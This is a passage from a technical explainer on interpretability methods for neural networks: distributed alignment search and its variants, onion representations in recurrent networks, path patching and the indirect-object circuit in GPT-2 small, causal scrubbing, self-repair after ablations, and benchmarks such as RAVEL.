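where the sum runs over pairs of base b and source s. A(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after the swap, and N_R(b, s) is the network's probability for each possible answer after the distributed intervention. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer. If that probability is 0.9, the pair adds 0.11 to the loss, and if it is 0.1, the pair adds 2.3. With two variables, each pair becomes a triple of one base and two sources.

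DAS minimizes this loss instead of maximizing IIA directly because a tiny change in the rotation usually changes none of the network's answers, so IIA usually has a zero gradient and gradient descent can't improve it. Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of loss to change the network's weights, whereas DAS keeps the weights fixed and learns only the rotation used to describe the network's activations.

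### Equality and entailment

The first test in the 2023 paper used the equality task for two pairs of objects, this time with trained networks. Each object was a random vector. The networks had three hidden layers and were right on every test example, including those with objects that were not in the training data.

Geiger and colleagues proposed an algorithm with one variable per pair, representing whether its two items are equal. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 8 coordinates per variable, 0.97 with 2, and 0.88 with 1. No setting exceeded 0.67 in the second layer or 0.53 in the third.

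Groups of neurons did much worse. A search through groups of adjacent neurons reached 0.60 in the first layer, and the neuron-by-neuron assignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The second figure is higher because the search did not cover groups of scattered neurons, so neither is necessarily the highest that groups of neurons can reach.

An alternative algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step also gives the right answer on every input, but its IIA never rose above 0.55. The team then trained a second rotation inside the coordinates for the first pair's equality, to check whether they actually encoded the first object. The resulting IIA was about 0.51, which is chance level. The network seems to store the relation and not just the objects needed to compute it.

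The second test had a less welcome result. BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Without a negation, the answer depends only on whether the first word entails the second, and a negation reverses it. With 256 of the layer's 768 coordinates for each variable, DAS found a perfect match in layer 9 to an algorithm with one variable for negation and one for the relation between the words. But a further rotation split the relation's coordinates into separate parts for the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The layer had stored the two words separately. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the perfect match could not show whether the layer stored the relation itself or just the two words.

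For comparison, the best assignment of neurons near the learned rotation scored 0.51 on the BERT task. The paper also reports brute-force search scores for this task, but they are identical to those for the equality task in every layer and for every algorithm, probably because of a copying error.

These IIA scores all come from the pairs used in training and from the best of three runs, so they are probably somewhat high. The team checked whether DAS could produce a high score on a network that hadn't learned the task, by running it on equality networks with random weights that answered at chance. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layers were small. It rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, which suggests that a large enough layer contains some directions that score well by accident.

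### Price comparisons in Alpaca

DAS needs a fixed number of coordinates for each variable, and trying every number in a layer of 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made this number learnable in a version called Boundless DAS. After the rotation, the coordinates stand in a row, and a variable gets the stretch between two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. During training, the k-th coordinate takes a share of its value from the source equal to

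σ((k − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − k)/β),

and the rest from the base. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 3.5. If β is 1, the third and fourth coordinates take shares of 0.59 and 0.37 from the source. If β is 0.1, the shares are 0.99 and 0.01. Training lowers β gradually, so the boundaries start out soft enough for gradient descent to move them and end up sharp.

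Wu and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt asked it to say yes only if an item's price lay between two given amounts. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The team compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly, so they could not have chosen between them from Alpaca's answers alone.

| What the algorithm computes before its answer | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
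|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single interval | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The random rotations show how much of each score is possible without searching for the right directions. The two algorithms that check bounds score about 0.4 above this baseline, and the other two only about 0.1 above it. The search covered only token positions from the price onward, so the two smaller gains don't rule out that Alpaca stores the midpoint or the interval earlier in the prompt. The variables for the bound checks appeared around layer 10, just after the price, and again at the final token. Each took up 5% to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions.

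The rotation matrix alone has 16.8 million entries, so it might have overfitted the training prompts. Wu and colleagues tested learned rotations on new prompts without further training. A rotation learned with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 worked just as well with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51, where the best IIA was 0.95. When they put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the best IIA was 0.83, compared with 0.86 in the main experiment.

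These transfer tests matter because DAS can find directions that seem to work even in a model that cannot do the task. In a model with Alpaca's design but random weights, which could not do the task at all, DAS found directions in the first layer with an IIA of up to 69%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. DAS could even find directions that made this untrained model say "dog" or "give". All of these directions failed completely on the new prompts, with an IIA of 0%, and also failed in a second model with different random weights. The results for Alpaca are good evidence because they passed the same tests.

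Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly. The best IIA was still 0.71, and the same places in the network scored well. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts but narrowly misses the right answer. This conclusion is more tentative than the others because an IIA of 0.71 is not very far above chance for a task with two answers.

### Choosing tokens and directions automatically

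Researchers who use DAS or Boundless DAS still have to try token positions one by one or guess the right one. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the positions. This network takes a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on both prompts, and computes which tokens to pair and which directions to swap. With the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the source prompt "I love Paris", it pairs the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris", and after the swap the language model answers "France".

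To pick directions for a concept, HyperDAS starts from one fixed set of perpendicular directions and reflects it in a mirror whose orientation depends on the concept. A reflection preserves right angles, so each concept gets its own set of perpendicular directions. In the main experiments on Llama 3 8B, each set had 128 directions out of 4,096.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. RAVEL measures how often a swap changes the intended attribute, such as a laureate's birth year, and how often it leaves other attributes alone, such as the laureate's field of study. The overall score is the average of the two. HyperDAS scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that learns to meet several of these requirements at once but always intervenes on the last token of the name. Training HyperDAS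 took about 2.4 times as much computation. A single HyperDAS model for all five domains scored 80.7.

The higher score does not necessarily mean that HyperDAS locates concepts better. The best version could read an attribute at one token and write it at another. For three-token city names, it nearly always read from the last token but tended to write to the one before it. If a concept has a definite location, reading and writing should both use it. A version that treats both prompts alike scored only 76.9, mainly because it did badly on verbs, though it did slightly better than the best version on cities and physical objects.

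A network that helps choose the intervention can also learn to score well on the test without finding the directions of any concept. HyperDAS, for example, could have compared the attribute in the instruction with the one in the base prompt, and intervened at an effective location only when the two matched. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the base prompt's attribute from the second network. They also added a penalty that pushed the second network to pair tokens one to one, because without the penalty it paired the last token of the source's name with many tokens of the base. The penalty had to be moderate, because when it was too strong, the second network blended many activations together, which is closer to steering the model than to interpreting it. Alpaca and Llama 3 8B are much smaller and older than current models, so the results may not carry over to those.

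### What the method presupposes

DAS can only test an algorithm that someone has thought of. If every algorithm tested fails, the network may use one that nobody has proposed. Wu and colleagues point out that a perfect IIA identifies a correct causal structure but perhaps not the only one, and the BERT experiment is an example.

The method also needs pairs of inputs that separate the variables. In the network with p + q and p − q, if every base has the same q as its source, swapping the whole layer always gives the right answer, because copying q along with p changes nothing. If a researcher then allows two coordinates for p, DAS reports a perfect match without separating p from q. A pair such as base (3, 4) and source (5, 1) exposes the mistake, since swapping the whole layer gives 51 and the algorithm gives 54. For this reason, RAVEL includes cases in which the answer should stay the same.

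The remaining assumption is that each variable occupies a set of directions, since a rotation can't isolate it otherwise. DAS therefore depends on some form of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, that networks encode some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they encode all concepts this way.

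*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a layer stores features as directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. Even if both are true, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates Park and colleagues' formal definition for concepts that are either present or absent. One of its conditions is that moving the model's activation vector along the concept's direction makes the concept more probable.

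The evidence for the weak version is strong. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of places and dates in language models, and Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such directions. It proves that they arise in a simplified mathematical model of language as a by-product of learning which words are probable in which contexts. The argument does not depend on the network's architecture.

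Rotations may not be enough even if the linear representation hypothesis is correct, contrary to what Geiger and colleagues write, because a rotation keeps its axes at right angles and two concepts may lie along directions that are not. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two concepts by adding multiples of u = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. The base has neither concept and the source has one unit of each, so their activations are (0, 0) and (1.5, 0.866). Taking only the amount of u from the source should give (1, 0). Swapping the coordinate along u gives (1.5, 0) instead, because the source's unit of w adds 0.5 to that coordinate. Swapping any other single coordinate would move the base in the wrong direction, and swapping both would copy the whole source. A linear change of coordinates that allows axes that are not at right angles would solve this, but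 DAS does not search for one.

### Onion representations

Csordás and colleagues found networks in which no linear method worked. They trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols chosen at random from a set of 30. The vector at the end of the input has to hold the whole sequence, so the researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions.

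They looked for these directions with a form of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each position gets. When this failed for the smaller networks, they tried assigning directions to pairs of neighboring symbols. The table compares both attempts with a third intervention, which they designed after seeing the networks' internal gates close gradually as the sequence went on. Each number is the share of cases in which the entire output sequence was correct.

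| Size of the vector | Ordinary task | Directions for single positions | Directions for pairs of symbols | "Onion" intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The smallest networks store a symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's length. In a simplified version with two symbols, a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), and these vectors are multiplied by 1, 0.1 or 0.01 for the first, second or third position. The sequence "a b b" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0, 0.01) = (1, 0.11). To read it, the network first identifies the largest component, which is a. It subtracts (1, 0), finds b in what remains, subtracts (0, 0.1), and finds the last b. Csordás and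 colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

No rotation can separate the positions, because every direction mixes all of them. We can still change the symbol at a single position, just as we can change one digit of 3471 and leave the rest. To turn the second symbol from b into a, we add 0.1 × (a − b), which is (0.1, −0.1), and get (1.1, 0.01), the code for "a a b". The intervention in the last column of the table works this way, with learned vectors for the symbols and learned scales for the positions. When the researchers prevented it from learning how the scales shrink, its success rate in networks of size 64 fell from 87% to 21%.

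DAS succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, so small size alone doesn't explain why it failed. Without this feedback, a network cannot remove the symbols one by one and has to store them in another way. The onion code also suits a small vector because it needs only 30 directions at several scales, instead of separate directions for all 270 combinations of symbol and position.

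The comparison in the table is slightly uneven. The test for single positions swaps about half of the sequence at once, while the onion intervention replaces one symbol and requires knowing which symbol that is. But the test for pairs also changes one symbol at a time, and it fails just as badly in the smallest networks.

Onion representations refute the strong version of the hypothesis, but so far only for small recurrent networks on a task that suits such representations, which let a network retrieve items in order but not look up an arbitrary one. Csordás and colleagues think transformers could also learn them, because a language model has to fit very many features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test this. Because some networks learn such representations, a low IIA from DAS can mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the network encodes its variables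 non-linearly.

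## Attention heads as units

Distributed alignment search must learn new directions for every algorithm it tests. Attention heads do not have to be found this way because they are parts of the architecture, and most studies of attention layers have used them as units. Whether a head can also correspond to a variable in an algorithm depends on whether the head does one job or several, and on how the rest of the network responds when a researcher changes the head.

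### Why a head is a natural candidate

Each head has its own four weight matrices. Two of them, the query and key matrices, determine which positions the head attends to. The query matrix turns the stream vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at each available position into a key. The head multiplies the query by each key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get a score for each position. The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2.2 and 0 become weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. The value and output matrices determine what the head moves from the positions it attends to.

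A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so a researcher can swap one head's output without changing the others in that layer. Swapping only a head's query, keys or values shows which of these carries the information the head relies on. Each head also writes to only a small part of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of it.

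### Path patching on three components

Swapping a head's output affects everything downstream, so it doesn't show which later component used that output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to identify that component. Geiger and colleagues classify path patching as a *recursive* interchange intervention because the inserted value comes from a run that already contained an interchange intervention.

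Suppose a model has three heads in successive layers, and each outputs a single number. Head A copies the input x, head B outputs 2A, head C outputs A + B, and the model's answer is A + B + C. On the base input x = 1, the heads hold 1, 2 and 3, and the answer is 6. On the source input x = 5, they hold 5, 10 and 15, and the answer is 30. To measure the direct connection from A to C, a researcher does the following:

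1. Run the model on the source and record A = 5.
2. Run it on the base and record A = 1 and B = 2.
3. Run it on the base again with A set to 5 and B frozen at 2. C now computes 5 + 2 = 7. Record this value.
4. Run it on the base a last time with C set to 7 and A and B at their ordinary values. The answer is 1 + 2 + 7 = 10.

The connection from A to C therefore raises the answer by 4. Swapping A with nothing frozen would raise it by 24. Of the remaining 20, 16 pass through B and 4 go straight from A to the answer. The effects add up exactly only because the model is linear. Without the freeze in step 3, C would be 15 and the answer 18, which mixes the effect of the direct connection with that of the path through B. Wang and colleagues froze all other heads but let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" path in their work can still run through MLPs.

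### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm for this task finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

"Interpretability in the Wild" uses sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It measures the difference between the model's logits, or raw scores, for the two names. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The source inputs use the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

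The team searched backward from the output. Path patching from each head to the logits showed that three heads, 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0), 9.9 and 10.0, strongly pushed the output toward the right name. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on that name. To check that they copy what they attend to, the team passed the vectors of various names through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these heads *name movers*.

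Next, they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four. When they patched these four, the name movers paid more attention to John, so the heads' normal effect is to steer attention away from him. Repeating the procedure on the inputs of these heads led to earlier ones. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
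| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the repetition by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end and steer the name movers away from John, the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
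| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

One experiment comes close to testing a variable of the algorithm. The team replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their values on altered sentences, to separate the signal for which name occurs twice from the signal for where that name first occurs. The table shows the resulting difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

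| | Name signal unchanged | Name signal random | Name signal inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position signal unchanged** | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| **Position signal inverted** | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Inverting both signals makes the model predict "John" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary". The four heads together therefore behave much like a variable for the name to avoid. Position matters more than identity, since inverting the position signal alone changes the answer.

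### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues first tested *faithfulness*, which here means only that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over the sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. The circuit kept 87% of the whole model's score difference.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out important parts. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits and answers "yes" if either of them does. One subcircuit alone reproduces the behavior, but the explanation has missed half of the mechanism. The test of *completeness* therefore removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M. If F is the average score difference, then

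|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search that added heads to K one by one to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete.

A simpler circuit shows why both tests are necessary. It left out the backup and negative name movers and a few minor heads, but did better on the first test than the 26-head circuit. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. Removing whole classes of heads quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, and therefore a worse explanation.

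Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, a second "Mary" should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they added another "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

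The explanation covers only attention. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. A researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of the network carry which of the algorithm's variables, and which connections matter. The researcher then replaces the values of everything that should not matter with values from random inputs, and the values of each part that should matter with values from inputs on which the variable it carries is the same. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

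In the four-bit network from earlier, neurons 1 and 2 carry P (whether a = b), neurons 3 and 4 carry Q (whether c = d), and the output is true when P and Q agree. For the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the output is false.

1. Starting from the output, the test draws a random input for which the algorithm gives the same answer, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Here P is false and Q is true.
2. It fills the first pair of neurons from a random input where P is false. The input (0, 1, 1, 1) gives them the values 0 and 1.
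3. It fills the second pair from a random input where Q is true, which gives 0 and 0.
4. It fills neuron 5, which nothing reads, from any input.

The pairs have different sums, so the network still outputs false. The test can also refute the claim that neuron 1 alone carries P and neuron 2 is irrelevant. On the base (1, 0, 0, 1), where the right answer is true, the test may take neuron 1's value from an input with a = 0 and b = 1, and neuron 2's value from an input with a = b. Both values are 0, so the network treats a and b as equal and outputs false.

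Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose the random inputs and never intervenes on it. It therefore doesn't show that the network and the algorithm respond alike when a variable changes. In the example, an algorithm that gave the opposite answer on every input would pass equally well, because it sorts the inputs into the same classes. An interchange intervention would reveal the error.

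### Revising what the heads carry

Wang and colleagues suspected that the position signal encoded the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but they weren't sure. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of each attention layer and removed its features one at a time while GPT-2 small did the task. Three features in layer 5 had a noticeable effect, and all three seemed to depend on whether the repeated name had come before or after the word "and", rather than on the distance.

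They then tested this idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with values from altered sentences. When they changed the names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of the score difference, measured against setting these outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. The distance between the names therefore matters little and the word "and" matters a lot, although the 43% suggests that the heads also use some other cue or treat "alongside" partly like "and". The heads that Wang and colleagues identified are still part of the circuit, but the variable they carry is now described differently.

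### Do heads have only one job?

The indirect-object sentences show what a head does in a single task. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a finding by Janiak and colleagues that one head in a four-layer transformer has several functions, depending on context.

Kissane and colleagues looked for polysemantic heads among all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The input to their autoencoders was the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, so each feature's direction has one segment per head. They defined a head's share of a feature as the length of its segment divided by the sum of all the segments' lengths. For each head, they then inspected the ten features with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

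This estimate depends on people's judgment of which features belong together, so the team checked one head without the autoencoder. Features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also completes web addresses. The team built a dataset for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks. The head also has a third role as one of the eight backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

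It is harder to decide whether a head's different uses count as different jobs. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", it attends to B and predicts it. In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads attend in the same way, but later heads use their output as a sign that a name has occurred before. One could call this one operation with two uses. Heads with the same label can also differ. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 continues a pattern after a single matching token, whereas head 5.1 mostly needs at least two. When they shortened longer matches in real text to one token, 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's averaged 0.43.

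### Functions that span several heads

A head can have several functions, and one function can span several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) calls this combination *attention superposition* and cites a model constructed by Jermyn and colleagues in which two heads carry out five separate attention functions. Setting either head disturbs several functions, much as setting a neuron in the triangle network disturbs several features. The heads still satisfy the laws for separate variables, but there are too few of them for each function to have its own.

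To find such functions in trained models, He and colleagues replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads that can each write in only one direction. They trained these heads to reproduce the original layer's output with only a few active at a time. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, and 64 were active for each token. About 25% of the small heads corresponded to several original heads. One that predicts "you" in repeated phrases drew almost equally on two original heads in layer 5.

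Some units in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, have very specific roles. On the prompt "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. However, the small heads were trained to imitate the layer, so their roles may partly reflect the design of the heads rather than the layer itself.

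In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular value decomposition to split the original weights of the attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. This procedure writes a matrix as a sum of simple maps that each read one direction and write another. The read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions. Ahmad et al. then trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible. On their data for the indirect-object task, about 9% of the directions were enough for 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model.

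The paper describes three directions within name mover 9.6. One separates names from actions, with average activations of 3.5 and −4.4, another responds to names in general, and the third responds mainly to the first token of a text. These descriptions are based on activations, and the paper acknowledges that the causal role of each direction remains unsettled. Directions at right angles can be set separately, but the directions that a matrix calculation picks out may not match a head's functions.

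*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for functions that span heads. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. The method aims for pieces such that the model needs only a few for any given input and gives nearly the same output even when an adversary chooses which of the others to weaken or remove. It treats all heads in a layer together, so a piece can lie within one head or extend across several. In the second attention layer, every query and key piece spanned more than one head.

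Weights in several heads do not prove a shared function, so the team examined attention to the previous token. One head in the layer specializes in this, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But one pair of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix, favors recent tokens in several heads. When the team removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on average attention to recent tokens.

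The query piece also combines with a different key piece to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks. Each function therefore belongs to a query-key pair, and removing just the query piece disrupts both functions. The heads seem to read somewhat different information from the tokens they attend to, which may be why the model has several heads attending to the same place.

### When other parts compensate

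Ablation assumes that the rest of the network carries on as before, which may not be true. In an early example, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the indirect-object circuit, and the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads began to favor the right name. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports that when models recall facts, removing a whole attention layer increases the effect of another.

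Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later parts of a model compensate for the loss of a single head's output on ordinary training text. They computed the head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, and then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for about 0.3. In models of several families and sizes, they found such compensation on average for many heads in later layers. But it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and replacing the output sometimes raised the score.

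Part of the effect, possibly 30%, involves no other head at all. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

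Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% shrinkage therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Compensation also makes some heads hard to find. A perfect backup has no effect while the main heads work, so it looks irrelevant when removed from the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measured every other head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once without the three name movers, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads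 are missing. Adding the highest-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

"Backup" suggests that a head waits until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most such parts work all the time. They moved an important unit gradually from its normal value to its value on a paired input with the opposite answer. On their scale, λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway, and −1 at the opposite value. They found that another unit's contribution to the original answer usually followed a straight line,

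contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the contribution is −1 in the normal model, 1 at the halfway point, and 3 after a full swap. A researcher who compared only the normal and the ablated model would think that the unit had switched from harmful to helpful. In fact, it follows the same rule throughout and always pushes against the important unit.

Most of the evidence comes from four language models that classified statements as true or false. Of 81 units that the important units could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the important unit. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two new values with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three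 may work differently, so the linear pattern doesn't yet explain all compensation.

Whatever the mechanism, a small drop after an ablation is poor evidence that a head was unimportant. Path patching to the output showed large effects for the name movers because it froze the other heads. Removing the name movers had little effect because the other heads could respond. Interchange interventions have the same problem. If the response is linear, a full swap produces twice as much of it as removing the signal does, so testing the name movers alone could give a low IIA even if they carry the right variable.

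### Choosing between a head, part of a head and a set of heads

A whole head is the right unit when all the information it moves, on the inputs an explanation covers, belongs to a single variable. A researcher can test this by replacing the head's output with its output on another input. The answer should stay the same if the two inputs share the variable's value but differ in other respects, and change as the algorithm predicts if the value differs. If the explanation is meant to hold beyond one task, the swap also needs testing on other text, because head 10.2 could pass on sentences about Mary and John and still carry digits or parts of web addresses elsewhere.

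If swapping the head's output changes the answer when the variable stays the same, the head probably carries something else that matters, and a subspace of its output is a better candidate. Distributed alignment search can look for this subspace within the head's 64 dimensions, a much smaller space than the full residual stream. The subspace has to pass the same checks as the head, including the check on other text.

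A set of heads is a better unit than a single head when one head has a clear direct effect but swapping it barely changes the answer. Other heads may then carry the same information or counteract the change, so all of them have to be swapped together, as the four S-inhibition heads were. The set should be as small as possible, because swapping every head transfers so much information from the source input that the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the variable. When two variables depend on the same heads, as the functions in Bushnaq and colleagues' model do, the units have to be subspaces that extend across several heads.

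## How the candidate units compare in tests

The experiments described so far mostly tested one kind of unit at a time, each on its own tasks. Comparing the units requires shared tasks and a shared score. The score must measure partial matches, because algorithms rarely match trained networks exactly.

### Degrees of faithfulness

An exact transformation requires the network and the algorithm to agree after every intervention that has a translation. The general theory of Geiger and colleagues relaxes this to an *approximate transformation*, which has three ingredients:

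- a similarity measure, which compares the state of the algorithm after an intervention with the translated state of the network
- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts
- a summary statistic, such as the average or the worst case, which turns all the comparisons into one number.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one such combination. Its similarity measure is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, its distribution is over pairs of base and source inputs, and its statistic is the average.

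Changing the distribution of test pairs can change which unit looks best. In the four-bit network from earlier, neurons 1 and 2 together carry P (whether a = b), neuron 1 alone carries part of P, and the rest of the network doesn't use neuron 5's output. The table gives each candidate's IIA for P when the swap should change the answer in all, half or a tenth of the pairs.

| Group assigned to P | All pairs call for a change | Half do | A tenth do |
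|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | 50% | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| Neuron 5 | 0% | 50% | 90% |

Neuron 5 has no effect on anything, but it scores higher than neuron 1 when fewer than about 27% of the pairs require a change. The ranking also depends on the statistic, since neurons 1 and 5 tie at zero if we score each candidate by its worst case.

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) found a similar reversal in Gemma 2 2B. They learned 16 directions in one layer that carry the model's choice among four options in a science question. They trained one version on the correct answers and another on the probabilities the model gave the options. When the model had answered the source question wrongly, a swap using the second version passed on that wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the first. But the first version scored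 slightly higher, at about 71% against 70%, on a standard measure that leaves out questions the model gets wrong. Which version is better depends on whether the aim is to explain all the model's answers or only its correct ones.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Changing a unit that stands for one concept should change that concept and nothing else. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark, on which Sun and colleagues later tested HyperDAS. It includes 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

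Suppose a researcher proposes that a unit encodes a city's continent. They copy its value from a prompt about Tokyo into two prompts about Paris. After "Paris is in the continent of", the model should output "Asia", and after "People in Paris speak", it should still output "French". The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that produce the intended continent, and the *Iso* score is the share that still produce the correct language. The overall score is their average. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50% on prompts the model answers correctly, because Cause would be 0% and Iso 100%.

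The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, with swaps at the last token of the entity's name. The table shows the overall scores for entities and for prompt wordings that were not in the training data.

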